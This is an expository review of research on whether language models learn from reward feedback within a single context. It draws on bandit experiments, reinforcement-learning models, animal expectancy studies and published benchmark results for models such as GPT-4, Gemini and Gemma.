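# Whether Pretrained Language Models Learn from Reward Feedback Within a Single Context

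## What it would mean to learn from reward without changing the weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its context, which is all the text it receives before that output. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but putting examples or records of earlier attempts in the context can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. Researchers call this in-context learning. In-context reinforcement learning is the special case in which the context holds a record of rewards and those rewards make the model better at a task.

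Animals keep what they learn in their nervous systems, and most learning programs keep it as stored numbers. A language model with fixed weights carries only text from one output to the next, so it is unclear why its choices improve after a run of scores. The model may have used the scores to estimate how much reward each action is likely to bring, or it may have continued a document about someone who tries things and gets scores, much as it would continue a recipe.

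### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to "your" and "that". The unit is actually a token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step many times produces a long answer, and every token the model has produced becomes part of the input for the next.

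Conversations work the same way. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the context to working memory. On each turn, the software sends the model the new message and the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. The newest Claude models accept up to a million tokens. If someone deletes a line from the record before the next turn, the model answers as though the line had never existed. Products that appear to remember earlier sessions store text and put it back into the context, and when a conversation grows too long, the software may replace its older parts with a summary.

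Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and with its older models Anthropic strips that reasoning from earlier turns before feeding the conversation back. If the reasoning included a judgment that one option looked better than another, that judgment is gone on the next turn. The model therefore has to rebuild any expectation about the options from the remaining text each time it reads the conversation.

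The weights come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In pretraining, an algorithm uses an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to adjust the weights so that the model gives more probability to the word that came next. Instruction tuning applies the same procedure to instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, the developer supplies pairs of continuations, of which people have accepted one and rejected the other, and uses reinforcement learning or a similar method to make the accepted kind more likely. The last two stages together are usually called fine-tuning. Developers have since added training that teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and a model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

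Reward can affect a model in two ways. During alignment, an algorithm uses reward to change the weights, and the model need never receive the reward as text. In use, the reward is text in the context, such as a line with a machine's name and the figure 0.5. What the model does with that line depends on habits it acquired in pretraining or fine-tuning. Most of the models that researchers have tested had been fine-tuned, so a result with one of them does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough to produce it.

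Prompts often include a few solved examples, or demonstrations, before the real question. Jurafsky and Martin report that demonstrations can help even when their answers are wrong, and suggest that the main benefit is showing the model the task and the format. A model may likewise do better after a page of scores for reasons that have little to do with the scores.

### Reward and the bandit problem

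A reward is a number or a success-or-failure mark that records how good an action was, without indicating what to do instead. Verbal feedback is a critique, an error message or a written lesson, and it may contain both a diagnosis and a remedy. For a programmer, a bare report that the tests failed is a reward, while an error message that identifies a division by zero on line 40 is verbal feedback and provides most of the information needed for the fix. Improvement after verbal feedback is therefore weaker evidence of learning from reward, since the model may simply have followed advice. In practical systems, a program called a scaffold runs the model's attempts, collects both kinds of feedback and writes them into the next prompt. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including the actions taken and what the model observed.

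The simplest task for studying reward by itself is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version with two machines and a thousand choices. Each choice pays either 1 or 0, and the probability of getting 1 is 0.2 on one machine and 0.8 on the other. The player tries to earn as much as possible without knowing these probabilities.

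The problem is hard because the player never learns what the other machine would have paid. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, draw the usual distinction between exploration (trying an option to find out its worth, even if that lowers reward in the short run) and exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far). A player who only exploits can get stuck on the worse machine. Suppose the player follows the greedy rule, trying each machine once and then always choosing the one with the higher average. With the two machines above, there is a 4% chance that the good machine fails on its single trial while the bad one pays. The good machine's average is then zero and the bad machine's always stays above zero, so the player chooses the bad machine forever.

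The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best option. Each pull of the worse machine adds 0.6 to the regret on average, so a player who picks at random for a thousand rounds ends with a regret of about 300. A learner's regret per pull should shrink as the record grows.

This task can be given to a language model entirely in text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, told Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, that it would visit four casinos with two slot machines each. The prompt then listed the machine chosen on each visit so far and the dollars it had paid out. It ended by asking which of two machines to choose, with a blank for the machine's letter. After each answer, their program drew a win or a loss, added it to the list and sent back the longer prompt, so the list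 was the only link between one choice and the next.

### Expected values and prediction errors

An expected value, in this setting, is an estimate of how much reward an option will bring. The best-known account of how such an estimate might change with experience is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from 1972:

V_new = V + a(r − V)

V is the current estimate for an option and r is the reward just received. The prediction error, r − V, is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* (Neville, Mendl and colleagues, 2023) explains the rule with a rat that approaches a trough when a light comes on and finds a varying amount of sugar solution. If the rat expects 10 drops and gets 20, and a is 0.3, its estimate rises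 to 13.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives a weighted average of past rewards in which older rewards count less. If the learning rate a is 0.3, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. A higher rate makes the average adjust faster when rewards change, but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner designed the rule for conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food or a shock. In its original form, as *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the error is the gap between the outcome and the summed predictions of all the signals present. If a light already fully predicts food and an experimenter adds a tone, almost no error remains, so the animal learns almost nothing about the tone. In a bandit, the player pulls one arm at a time, so the sum has a single term and the rule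 takes the short form above.

Estimates do not choose anything by themselves. A common way of turning them into choices is the softmax rule. With two arms it reads:

P(B) = exp(b × V(B)) / (exp(b × V(A)) + exp(b × V(B)))

P(B) is the probability of choosing B, and the slope b controls how strictly the choice follows the estimates. At b = 0 the player picks at random. As b grows, the player chooses the arm with the higher estimate more often. At intermediate values the player still occasionally tries the other arm, which is a crude form of exploration.

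Language models also use a softmax, but the scores it takes as input are not necessarily estimates of reward. A model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns those scores into the probabilities used to sample the next token. If the next token is to name an arm, the scores for "A" and "B" reflect everything that makes each token likely at that point, including how often the letter has appeared and which option the prompt mentioned last. A good fit between the Rescorla-Wagner rule and a model's choices also does not show that the network contains a quantity like V.

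### What animals expect

Psychologists argued over a very similar problem in the first half of the twentieth century. A hungry rat that runs the same maze every day makes fewer and fewer wrong turns, and they disagreed about why. Stimulus-response theorists held that the rat acquired connections between sights, smells and movements, which were strengthened either by repetition alone or by the food that followed. The rat did not need to anticipate anything. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, held that the rat learns what leads to what. Ormrod (2008) describes the contrast in terms of timing: for Tolman, the expectation of reinforcement affects the response that follows it, whereas for his opponents reinforcement affects the response that came before.

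Several experiments favoured Tolman. Hugh Blodgett let some rats wander through a six-unit maze for days without food at the end, and they showed little sign of learning. Once they had found food there, their errors dropped steeply over the following days, so they must have learnt much of the layout without reward. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty in a Y-shaped maze with food on the left and water on the right. Later they made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test, the hungry rats went left and the thirsty rats went right more often than chance would explain. A habit reinforced by food or water could hardly explain this, because the rats had wanted neither during training.

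The most vivid evidence came from experiments that replaced a food the animal expected with a different one. In 1928 Otto Tinklepaugh, working in Tolman's laboratory, let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys normally eat lettuce, but these left it and searched for the banana, and some turned aggressively on the experimenter (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026, *Frustrative nonreward*). The same year Elliott reported that rats used to finding wet cereal at the end of a maze rejected the sunflower seeds he had substituted. The rats are the closer parallel to learning from feedback, because their expectation depended on past reward, whereas the monkeys had seen the food being hidden.

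We can define what a rat expects by its behavior, without saying what it feels or thinks. In a 1946 paper, reprinted as Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1992), the researchers did this for the phrase "expects food at location L". Under stated test conditions, the phrase is true of a rat if and only if the rat runs down a certain path. This kind of definition can also apply to a machine.

The animal work suggests four criteria for a reward expectancy. First, it concerns a particular action, such as pulling arm B. Second, it is built from feedback the learner has received, so different feedback would have produced a different expectancy. Third, the learner compares the result with what it expected, and the difference has effects. Fourth, the expectancy guides later choices. A language model whose tone turns gloomy after a string of failures does not yet meet the first criterion, because the gloom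 is not tied to a particular action. A model that rates slot machines poorly because the web is full of warnings about gambling fails the second, because its opinion did not come from feedback. A model that states each arm's average correctly and then picks the worse arm fails the fourth.

The comparison is the hardest of the four to establish. A rat cannot reread its earlier runs, so it must carry some estimate forward and correct it. But a language model has the entire record in its context at every step, so it could estimate each arm's win rate by dividing its wins by its pulls, without computing a prediction error.

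The question bears on the welfare of AI systems because some theories hold that frustration requires an expected reward that fails to come. Green and colleagues distinguish this from plain nonreward, in which the animal expects no reward and gets none. On those theories, a bad score could frustrate a system only if it expected reward. A system that did would meet one condition for frustration but might still feel nothing.

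### Three accounts of a change in behaviour

If a model's choices shift after it reads a list of actions and scores, the simplest explanation is copying, in which the model repeats an action because it appears in the context, whatever reward followed it. Wilson and Collins include a precise version of this for human players, which they call a choice kernel. It has the form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule but tracks the player's past choices and does not use the payoffs. They advise researchers to fit such alternatives as carefully as the hypothesis they favour. This advice suits language models because text is full of repetition, and a model that predicts text well will have learnt to expect it.

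In the subtler case of imitating a learner, the model produces what a person or program that learns from feedback would plausibly do next in a similar text. Pretraining offers plenty to imitate, since the web contains game logs, laboratory notes and textbook chapters on bandits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed some of their prompts with this possibility in mind. These prompts cast the model as a system that picks advertisements, because companies often use bandit algorithms for this and the scenario might lead the model to draw on its knowledge of them. They also cite experiments in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from reinforcement learning agents. The trained networks then behaved like reinforcement learners in context, including by exploring. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether a general-purpose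 model does so after ordinary training.

The reward-expectancy account holds that the model uses the scores to estimate what reward each action will bring, and chooses actions based on those estimates. This account has to satisfy all four marks. It may be compatible with imitation, because the most reliable way to predict a learner's next move could be to compute what the learner computes.

### Two arms, eight pulls

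A small example shows how well choices alone can distinguish between these accounts. A player has pulled arm A six times, winning the first time and losing the next five, and has pulled arm B twice, winning both times. The learning rate is 0.3, and the estimates for both arms start at 0.5, halfway between a loss and a win. The table gives one possible order of the pulls.

| Pull | Arm | Reward | Prediction error | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
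|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | A | 1 | +0.500 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| 2 | B | 1 | +0.500 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 3 | B | 1 | +0.350 | 0.650 | 0.755 |
| 4 | A | 0 | −0.650 | 0.455 | 0.755 |
| 5 | A | 0 | −0.455 | 0.319 | 0.755 |
| 6 | A | 0 | −0.319 | 0.223 | 0.755 |
| 7 | A | 0 | −0.223 | 0.156 | 0.755 |
| 8 | A | 0 | −0.156 | 0.109 | 0.755 |

The player's estimate ends at about 0.11 for A and about 0.76 for B. The errors on A shrink as the player comes to expect little from it. A softmax with a slope of 5 picks B about 96% of the time. A copier that matches the frequency of past pulls picks A 75% of the time, since A accounts for six of the eight pulls.

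The two predictions are far apart, and an experimenter can further distinguish the learner from the copier by reversing every reward while leaving the choices unchanged. A then has one loss followed by five wins, and B has two losses. The softmax learner now picks A about 96% of the time, while the copier still picks it 75% of the time. If a model's choices shift toward A after the reversal, it is using the rewards in some way and not purely copying.

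Each arm's estimate changes only when the player pulls that arm, so the final values would be the same if both pulls of B had come at the end. But the order does affect a copier that gives recent choices more weight. With the choice kernel set to the same rate and slope, and its counts starting from zero, the copier picks A about 98% of the time in the order shown, but B about 60% of the time if B's pulls come last. A choice of B would then be weak evidence of learning from reward.

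A choice of A is not conclusive either, because a model may have good expectancies and a habit strong enough to hide them. Wilson and Collins describe a combined model that adds the choice kernel to the learned values, for players who learn but also tend to repeat their choices. With both parts at a slope of 5, such a player picks A about 65% of the time after the pulls in the table, even though its estimates heavily favour B.

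A player can also use reward without forming an expectation of it. The win-stay, lose-shift rule, for example, repeats the last action if it was rewarded and switches if it was not. After the loss on A at the eighth pull, this rule chooses B, as the softmax learner probably will. A ninth pull can distinguish the two. If the player tries B and loses, win-stay, lose-shift returns to A, whereas the learner's estimate for B falls only to about 0.53 and the learner still picks B 89% of the time. Plain counting is harder to distinguish from the learner. After eight pulls, it gives average rewards of 0.17 for A and 1 for B, and a softmax on those averages picks B about 98% of the time.

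Imitation is even harder to distinguish from reward expectancy. A competent gambler in a story would move to B after seeing this record, so a model that writes the story well will write B. It would likewise follow the reversed rewards and stay with B after one loss. An imitator would choose A if the surrounding text suggested a gambler who believes that A is due for a win. But where the text suggests a sensible player, imitation of a learner and reward expectancy predict the same choice on every pull, so more pulls would not distinguish them.

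## Bandit experiments: how well models explore and exploit

Imitation and reward expectancy are rival explanations of good choices, so we first need to know how well language models choose. In the 2024 bandit experiments, most models chose badly, often about as badly as a simple program that never explores. Models that reason before they answer have since become very good at interpreting a record of rewards, but they are not as good at deciding what to try next.

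### Setting up and scoring the game

Many later experiments follow the design of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In their main task, the model chooses among five buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four do so with probability 0.4. Otherwise the reward is 0. As in the casino task, the prompt lists each past choice and its reward. It also gives the number of rounds.

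The gap of 0.2 between the best button and the rest makes this a fairly hard task. Even if a player spends 100 rounds pressing each button 20 times, each of the other four buttons still has roughly a one-in-eight chance of averaging at least as high as the best one.

For comparison, researchers have standard programs play the same game. Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, write the bonus as

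α × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the program has played that arm, and α sets how much it explores. Take α = 1 and two arms after 44 rounds. The first has an average of 0.55 from 40 pulls, and the second has 0.50 from 4 pulls. Their totals are about 0.86 and 1.47, so UCB plays the second arm, even though its average is lower. The bonus shrinks with every pull, and an arm that keeps disappointing soon loses its advantage.

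Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible true average. On each round it draws one value from every distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets explored. The third program is the greedy rule, which stops exploring once it has tried each arm. UCB and Thompson sampling lose less and less reward per round as a game goes on, but the greedy rule may not.

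Regret is the natural score, but it is noisy, and model calls cost enough that Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford only 10 or 20 games of 100 rounds for most prompts. That was too few to tell a good player from a bad one by reward, so they looked for two patterns that predict large losses in longer games. In a suffix failure, the player never chooses the best arm in the second half of the game. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps choosing all the arms about equally often.

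### GPT-4 and the missing averages

Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt in five ways, which gave 32 designs. The model pressed buttons or picked advertisements, and the prompt either hinted at the need to explore or did not. The history was either a raw list or a table of each arm's average reward and number of plays. The model either named one arm or gave probabilities for all of them, and it either answered at once or reasoned step by step. The researchers also varied the temperature, which sets how randomly the model draws tokens (at 0 it always takes the most probable one). They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. All three had been fine-tuned, and none was a reasoning model in the later sense. Because of cost, the researchers ran GPT-4 on only ten representative configurations in the main experiment.

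GPT-4 did best but still mostly failed. In 20 games of 500 rounds with the basic prompt (buttons, no hint, raw list, immediate answer), it stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60% of games. GPT-3.5 did worse, and Llama 2 had suffix failures as often as the greedy rule in some cases and much more often in others. The table gives some results from 100-round games. Its last column runs from 0, for a player who always presses a worse button, to 1, for a player who always presses the best one.

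| Player | Games with a suffix failure | Rounds on the arm with the best average so far | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus reasoning | 50% | 78% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt plus averages | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reasoning | 30% | 93% | 0.68 |
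| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt looks better than UCB on median reward alone. Half of its games went very well because it happened to settle early on the best button. In the other half, it missed that button and would never have recovered. In the longer games, its reward fell well below that of the two exploring programs.

Only the configuration in the last row succeeded. It needed the hint, averages computed by an outside program, and step-by-step reasoning, with a reminder at the end of the prompt because GPT-4 did not reliably reason without one. It had suffix failures in 3% of 40 further games of 200 rounds each. When the researchers replaced the averages with the raw list and kept everything else, the rate rose to 12%. Two other configurations, both of which had GPT-4 give probabilities, avoided suffix failures, but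 GPT-4 kept pressing the buttons almost equally often.

These averages are the expected values that a learner would have to form from the feedback. Forming them is the second of the four things that define a reward expectancy, so when a scaffold computes them, the model only has to act on the result. With averages and no reasoning, GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average in 99% of rounds, compared with 52% with the raw list.

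This comparison is loose because each configuration produced its own history. A smaller experiment with GPT-3.5 is cleaner because every prompt design received the same records. Random play, UCB and Thompson sampling generated three sets of 50 records, with 30 rounds in each record. Given the raw list and no room to reason, GPT-3.5 chose the arm with the best average in 34% to 50% of cases, depending on the set. Given the averages, it did so in 82% to 94%. GPT-3.5 could use averages supplied in the prompt but was poor at computing them itself.

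Two things weaken the conclusion that these models formed no values from raw history. First, a learner may not prefer the arm with the best average. A Rescorla-Wagner learner, for example, favours recent rewards and may rank the arms differently. Second, replacing the list with a table saves arithmetic but also removes the sequence of past presses, which a model that copies its past choices would continue. Some of the improvement may therefore come from there being less to copy. None of the 32 designs gave the list and the averages together, which would have helped to separate these effects.

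The hint to explore had an effect in other experiments too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) varied one sentence in the prompts they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. It told the model to maximise reward either by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success or by finding out which arm that was. The second wording lowered regret considerably. On two arms, it brought GPT-4 close to UCB and Thompson sampling when the gap was at least 0.4, but GPT-4 still struggled at a gap of 0.2. A model that explores when asked but otherwise commits early can explore to some extent, but does not reliably infer from the goal of maximising reward that it should.

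### More arms, more help

Nie and colleagues, at Stanford and Google DeepMind, turned the design into a benchmark called BanditBench. It has 16 ordinary bandit tasks with 5 or 20 arms, two sizes of gap or noise, and rewards that are either 0 or 1 or vary continuously. They tested Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights and two larger models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, with 30 runs of each task. They scored each combination of a model and a prompting or training method by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other combinations, across all tasks, in which it earned significantly more reward.

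UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons. With the raw list, Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5%, Flash won 27.7%, and the two Gemma models each won about 10% or less. With averages, Pro rose to 60.0% and Flash to 34.8%, but the larger Gemma model fell from 10.5% to 5.3%.

The researchers then added UCB's bonus to the prompt alongside each arm's average, so a model had only to add the two numbers and choose the arm with the largest total. Pro won 59.6% of its comparisons this way, no better than with averages alone. Flash's choices over time suggest part of the reason. With averages alone, Flash had played the best arm in 9.3% of rounds by round 100 and 10.7% by round 1,000. With the bonus, its share rose from 14.4% to 16.8% over the same period, while UCB's rose from 33% to 65%. In most games, Flash fixed its preferences early and hardly revised them in later rounds, even though the bonuses in the prompt indicated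 which arms deserved another try.

Examples of good play had mixed effects. When the context included five games played by UCB, with summaries in place of raw lists, Flash's win rate rose to 50.2%. With raw lists, the examples made no difference to Flash and made Pro slightly worse. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on UCB's games, Flash won 65.6% from the raw list, more than the larger Pro won with any kind of help. The raw list therefore contains enough information for a network of this kind to play well, but this network's weights had been changed for the task.

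The benchmark also includes contextual bandits, in which the best arm depends on the situation. The model recommends films to a series of users, each with a description and numbers representing their tastes. A short table of averages cannot summarise this history because each user is different. With the raw list, Flash won none of its comparisons and Pro won 7.1%, while a version of UCB for this task won 96.4%.

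### Choosing from a complete record

A model can play badly because it explores poorly or because it misreads the rewards. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested these abilities separately. For exploitation, they gave the model a finished record with the same number of recorded rewards for each of five arms, and asked which arm had the highest average. The model did not need to explore, and every record had a correct answer.

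GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly on this, and tended to do worse as the records grew longer or the top two arms came closer together. So they failed in the full game at least partly because they misread the record. The updated version of the experiment includes OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which reasons before answering. GPT-5-mini chose correctly every time from the raw list alone, at every gap and record length tested, so GPT-4's trouble working out averages is not a limit of language models in general.

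Contextual versions remain harder. In one set of puzzles, two numbers determined the reward for each of two buttons, and the model had to choose a button for a new pair of numbers. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but GPT-4 with a Python interpreter beat even GPT-5.2. Linear regression, a standard statistical method that suits this task exactly, scored highest. The researchers also wrote puzzles in words, with rewards that did not follow a linear rule. Regression got only about 70% of these right but still clearly beat GPT-5.2.

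To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked a model to propose a few promising actions from a huge set, then ran UCB on only those actions. Smaller models did this well. Ten films proposed by Mistral-7B led to an average score of 735, compared with 570 for ten films picked at random. The model drew on what it already knew about films and proposed them before receiving any reward, so its success isn't evidence about whether it learns from feedback.

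### Models of 2025 and 2026

Models that answer without reasoning still often play badly. *TextBandit* (2025) compared four small models with the reasoning text removed. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the larger Qwen3-8B and 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, so size alone does not explain the scores. Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason when it was supposed to give a short answer, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

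In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran the same Llama model at several temperatures, with 20 games of 500 rounds at each. At temperature 0, the model had suffix failures in 90% of games and chose the best arm in 10% of rounds. Its regret was 90, where 100 would mean never choosing the best arm. Regret was 48.5 for the greedy rule, 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 17.6 for UCB.

At temperature 1.5, however, the suffix failures disappeared. The model chose the best arm in 67.5% of rounds, and its regret fell to 34.6, below that of the greedy rule. More randomness by itself would only spread the choices more evenly, so the model's probabilities must have depended on the rewards in the record for it to choose the best arm so often. At temperature 0, it had rarely collected rewards from enough arms for this to matter. Gurjar and colleagues reduced the regret to 28.7 by having the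 model list several candidate actions. A program then chose among them using the model's own token probabilities, loosely at first and more strictly later, without computing any averages.

A high score can also be misleading. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play 200 games of 100 rounds each. Answers were limited to one token, which left no room for written reasoning. In each round, the model chose between Planet X, which had a 0.75 probability of yielding gold, and Planet Y, which had a 0.25 probability. At their better settings, all three models found gold about 73 or 74 times per game, close to the 75 expected from always choosing Planet X.

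But the models almost always began with X, whatever the odds, and X was the better planet in this task. A player who ignored the results and always chose X would also average 75. After a visit without gold, Gemini and DeepSeek switched planets only 1% or 2% of the time at temperature 0, and GPT-4.1 about 10%. These low rates rule out win-stay, lose-shift, which would earn about 62, but they could reflect either confident learning or a fixed habit.

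Reasoning clearly changes how models explore in simple tasks. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) distinguishes directed exploration, which favours options the player knows little about, from random exploration, which comes from noise in the choices. Models that could think before answering showed more directed exploration, and in a bandit with fixed odds they reached the human level. When the rewards changed over time, they explored less effectively than people did. Changing rewards make the task harder because old averages can be out of date, so a player has to retry arms that have done poorly.

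The newest result comes from *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026), which used three arms and ten games per condition. In the neutral condition, the labels were meaningless strings of characters. The paper scored regret from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored 0.15, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16 depending on the story around the task. Gemini and Qwen can both think before answering. OLMo 3.1, an open model the same size as Qwen3-32B that reasoned only because the prompt asked it to, scored between 0.29 and 0.47. Meaningful but misleading labels made some scores far worse.

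So current models, including fairly light ones, can play a simple bandit about as well as the standard algorithm. But the conditions were easy. The prompt supplied each arm's average reward, and the rewards in the games behind these scores had no noise, so a model only had to try each of the three arms once and then stay with the best. GPT-4 had a much harder task, with five buttons and noisy rewards. Harris and Slivkins provide evidence that a reasoning model can work out the averages from a noisy record by itself. The strongest models in these experiments are from the GPT-5 family, and developers have released better ones since.

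Models still struggled with larger search problems in early 2026. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a limited number of tries to find the best point in several kinds of environment. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited beat the models on every task, whatever the limit on tries. In one task, which required finding the highest of several hidden peaks, Qwen2.5-7B often found a lower peak early and spent most of its remaining tries near it.

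### Gathering evidence and using it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two abilities in the same game. A player has four buttons that light up red or green when pressed. One button, chosen at random, turns red 90% of the time, and the other three turn red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then has to name the biased button. Up to three buttons may be blocked in each round, so a player who favors one button sometimes has to press another.

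Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each button is the biased one. All four start at 25%. After the first press, the pressed button rises to 37.5% if the light is red, because the biased button is more likely to give red, and falls to about 6% if the light is green, because the biased button rarely gives green. The best final answer is the most probable button. With this game's odds, that is also the best button to press next, if it is available. A player who follows both rules names the right button in 67.8% of games. No strategy can do better, because short games often do not contain enough evidence.

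The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the presses that player made. The difference between 67.8% and that figure is the loss from gathering poor evidence, and the difference between that figure and the player's own success rate is the loss from using the evidence badly.

Fifty people took part, and 46 of them completed all 100 games. People succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of presses when gathering evidence and 5.8 through their final answers, while models using extended reasoning lost 5.1 and 2.9. Every model lost more than people did through its choice of presses.

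In the eight models that could run with either little or extended reasoning, extended reasoning reduced losses from using evidence poorly by 10.9 points on average, but losses from gathering it poorly by only 3.0. The difference remained after the researchers excluded games in which a model had pressed a blocked button or given an invalid answer. Less reasoning about the presses did not explain it either. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning for the presses and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet the presses improved less.

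Longer games test more directly whether a model uses what it has seen. Models with extended reasoning scored 40 points higher in games of 15 presses than in games of 2. Models that had to answer in a single token gained only about 3 points on average, although they received the same kind of record. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what the lights had shown. After 15 rounds, its final choice had on average a 52% probability of being the right button, compared with 80% with extended reasoning. Centaur models, which were fine-tuned on human decisions, performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models.

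This task tests how well a model uses evidence rather than whether it learns from reward, because a red light earns nothing and only the final answer counts. A model may estimate how likely a button is to turn red without treating red as a goal. The estimate still resembles a reward expectancy, since it concerns a particular action and is based on recorded outcomes. But a model could make good estimates and fail to pursue reward, or it could be good at repeating rewarded actions and poor at naming the biased button.

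"Exploration" is also unusual in this task because the best press is the button that already looks most likely, so a player who greedily follows the probabilities plays optimally. The models were weaker than people at consistently testing their leading candidate. In Krishnamurthy's task, GPT-4 more often had the opposite problem and stayed with one button for too long.

### Reading a regret score

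A model can have a reward expectancy and still have high regret. The greedy rule keeps a value for every arm, updates it after each pull and always picks the arm with the highest value, yet it abandoned the best of five arms in nearly half of its games. Its values accurately reflected the rewards it had received, but they were based on too few pulls. GPT-4 with averages and no reasoning behaved almost the same way. Llama's results at different temperatures also suggest that regret can be high for this reason, because the same weights did far better when chance made the early choices more varied.

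Exploration can even hide an expectancy. UCB sometimes plays an arm with a low average because there is little evidence about that arm. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the rewards had not affected the program. The share of rounds a player spends on the arm with the best average is therefore a poor measure of whether it has formed values. UCB's share was 76%, and the greedy rule's was 100%.

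Low regret is just as ambiguous. In an easy bandit, it may come from a habit that happens to suit the odds, as it could have with Planet X. In a harder one, it may come from averages that the model works out in writing before it answers. The model calculates these from the feedback on each action and uses them to choose, but this requires no prediction error. It would follow the same steps to find which class had the best average in a list of exam marks.

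## Bandit experiments that set reward against repetition and wording

In an ordinary bandit game, the most rewarding option also tends to be the one the player has chosen most often and most recently, so a model that picks it may be following either the rewards or the repetition. An experimenter can separate the two by making the rewards favour one option while some other feature of the text favours another. The earlier example of eight pulls did this, with repetition favouring arm A and reward favouring arm B.

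The feature competing with reward can also be an option's name or position. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 tended to choose Planet X even when both planets gave rewards equally often. These designs show only which influence is stronger in a given text.

### A hundred repetitions of one button

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) set reward against repetition in Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, none of which was a reasoning model in the later sense. The task had ten buttons named after colours, and each press gave a reward that varied randomly around that button's hidden average.

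A program pressed buttons at random to make short histories of 2 to 10 presses. The researchers then repeated the last press up to 100 times and computed the model's probability of choosing each button. They called a choice "greedy" if the button had the best reward so far, "frequent" if it had the most presses, and "other" if it had neither. A button with both counted as greedy, so a frequent choice always meant that another button in the history had a better reward.

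The 2-billion-parameter model chose the frequent option in 96% of cases and became more certain as the number of repetitions grew. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14% of cases and mostly chose greedily. It became less certain with more repetitions, the opposite of what we would expect if it were copying.

This is good evidence that the small model copied and that the large one used the rewards, but weaker evidence that the large model estimated each button's worth. In such short histories, most of the other buttons had been pressed at most twice, so finding the largest number in the list would usually give the same answer as comparing averages. The repeated button was also always the last one pressed, so the small model may have been copying the most recent press rather than the most frequent one.

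Schmied and colleagues compare the small model's copying to a known problem with programs trained to imitate recorded behaviour, which often learn to repeat the previous action. They suspect that pretraining has the same effect, and they tried to undo it with reinforcement learning. The 2-billion-parameter model wrote a rationale, chose a button and received a reward, which an algorithm used to adjust the model's weights. With ten or fewer repetitions, its share of frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. But the share of buttons that were neither frequent nor the best so far rose from 8% to 35%, so greedy choices rose only from about 22% to 30%. The increase in these other choices may be exploration or noise. With many repetitions, the trained model still copied heavily.

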